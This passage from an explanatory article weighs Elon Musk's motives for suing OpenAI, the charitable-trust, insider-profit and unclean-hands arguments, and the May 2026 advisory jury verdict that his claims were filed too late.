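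Simple greed is a weaker explanation. Musk sought about $150 billion in the federal case, but the money would have gone to OpenAI's nonprofit. He also wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman and return OpenAI to nonprofit status. Those orders would have damaged a competitor whether or not Musk received any money, so giving it up is only modest evidence of good faith. xAI also sued OpenAI, accusing it of stealing trade secrets. A federal judge dismissed that suit on 15 June 2026 because xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced a former xAI engineer to take them, as reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026). The suit was a second legal attack from the same competitor, though its failure does not prove a bad motive.

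Altman's private texts with Musk are some evidence that rivalry was not Musk's only motive. In the February 2023 exchange in which Altman called Musk a hero, Musk defended his attacks by citing the fate of civilisation, the same kind of reason he later gave in court. But OpenAI dates the start of xAI to March 2023, weeks later, so he may already have been preparing to compete.

The timing of the lawsuit doesn't show which explanation is right either. ChatGPT's success, Microsoft's $10 billion deal and the start of xAI all came between late 2022 and March 2023. Musk says the Microsoft deal made him realise that Altman and Brockman had betrayed the charity, but the timing could also fit jealousy over ChatGPT or a wish to compete through xAI.

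Musk criticized OpenAI publicly well before he had a rival AI company, tweeting in September 2020 that Microsoft had "captured" it. In November 2023 he said OpenAI should rename itself "super closed source for maximum profit AI", as NBC South Florida reported, and asked whether its change into a for-profit business was legal. The 2020 tweet makes it unlikely that he invented his objection to help xAI, but xAI may have given him a reason to take that objection to court.

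The documents support Kwon's account of what Musk asked for and what the founders refused, but not his suggestion that Musk felt regret. They show little more about Musk's motives than that he cared a great deal about who controlled OpenAI.

### Where motive could matter in court

Even if Kwon guessed right about regret, it would not have answered the lawsuit, because a legal claim can be valid whatever the plaintiff's motive. Musk's main claim in the federal case was breach of charitable trust, which depended on the terms of his gifts. Gonzalez Rogers told jurors that a donation can create such a trust if it is for a specific purpose, but not if it is for the charity's general purposes. Her example, reported in Local News Matters' *In the hands of humans*, was a gift to a hospital for research on a particular disease rather than to the hospital generally.

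Musk said he had given $38 million on two conditions, that OpenAI be open-source and remain a nonprofit. The judge found the evidence unclear but let the claim go to trial, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*. Musk's lawyers relied partly on messages from 2015. When Altman asked for $30 million over five years, Musk replied that they should discuss governance first because it was "critical", and weeks later Altman described plans for a "pure play" nonprofit. OpenAI answered that the donations were general support.

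Musk's lawyers also argued that insiders had profited, a dispute a court could decide without knowing whether Musk was jealous. Brockman's stake in the for-profit was worth about $30 billion, and Altman owned more than $1.65 billion in companies that had made deals with OpenAI, such as Helion Energy and Cerebras. OpenAI replied that the nonprofit was one of the best-funded charities in the world, with a stake worth about $200 billion.

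Musk's motive could still affect whether jurors believed him. His own testimony mattered because no signed contract set out conditions on his gifts, and a witness with a competing business has a reason to remember events in his favour. OpenAI's lawyers pressed this point hard, while Musk's lawyers attacked Altman as a liar and Brockman as a man who hid his financial ambitions behind the mission. Both sides had evidence for their attacks. Brockman testified that the mission came first for him, but he had written in his journal about how to make a billion dollars. Musk, who testified that AGI must be developed safely, had once called a young OpenAI safety researcher a "jackass" after the researcher warned him that a race to build it could be unsafe, Local News Matters reported.

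The other route was the defence of unclean hands, under which a court may refuse relief to a plaintiff whose own misconduct is tied to the dispute. OpenAI argued that Musk had tried to hire away its employees to build a rival AI business. It has also complained publicly that in 2017 he had its researchers help fix Tesla's self-driving software and then recruited one of them, Andrej Karpathy. For this defence, OpenAI needed to prove misconduct by Musk, and evidence of regret alone, or even of a wish to see a competitor fail, would not have been enough.

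### The outcome in court

After withdrawing the state case, Musk sued in federal court on 5 August 2024 and added Microsoft as a defendant in November. Under the statute of limitations, he had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. His charitable trust claim against OpenAI was therefore too late if, before 5 August 2021, he knew or should have known that he had it.

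Musk's early complaints made him look more sincere, but they now hurt his case by suggesting that he had known of his claims for years. Microsoft's lawyer kept returning to the 2020 tweet. Musk answered that Microsoft's 2019 and 2021 deals had not troubled him and that the breach came with the 2023 deal. The Daily Journal reported that Gonzalez Rogers had twice refused to end the case over timing because the two sides disputed the facts.

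On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, all nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it and dismissed the claims that day. The jury did not decide whether OpenAI had broken a charitable trust or whether Musk had unclean hands.

Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. Judge Gonzalez Rogers suggested that he would struggle there because the timing was a question of fact, according to Fortune (2026). The jury's verdict was advisory, and Shari Diamond, a law professor at Northwestern University, said in Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026) that such verdicts technically have "no standing" with a higher court. An appeal would therefore have to challenge Gonzalez Rogers's own decision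 that Musk sued too late.
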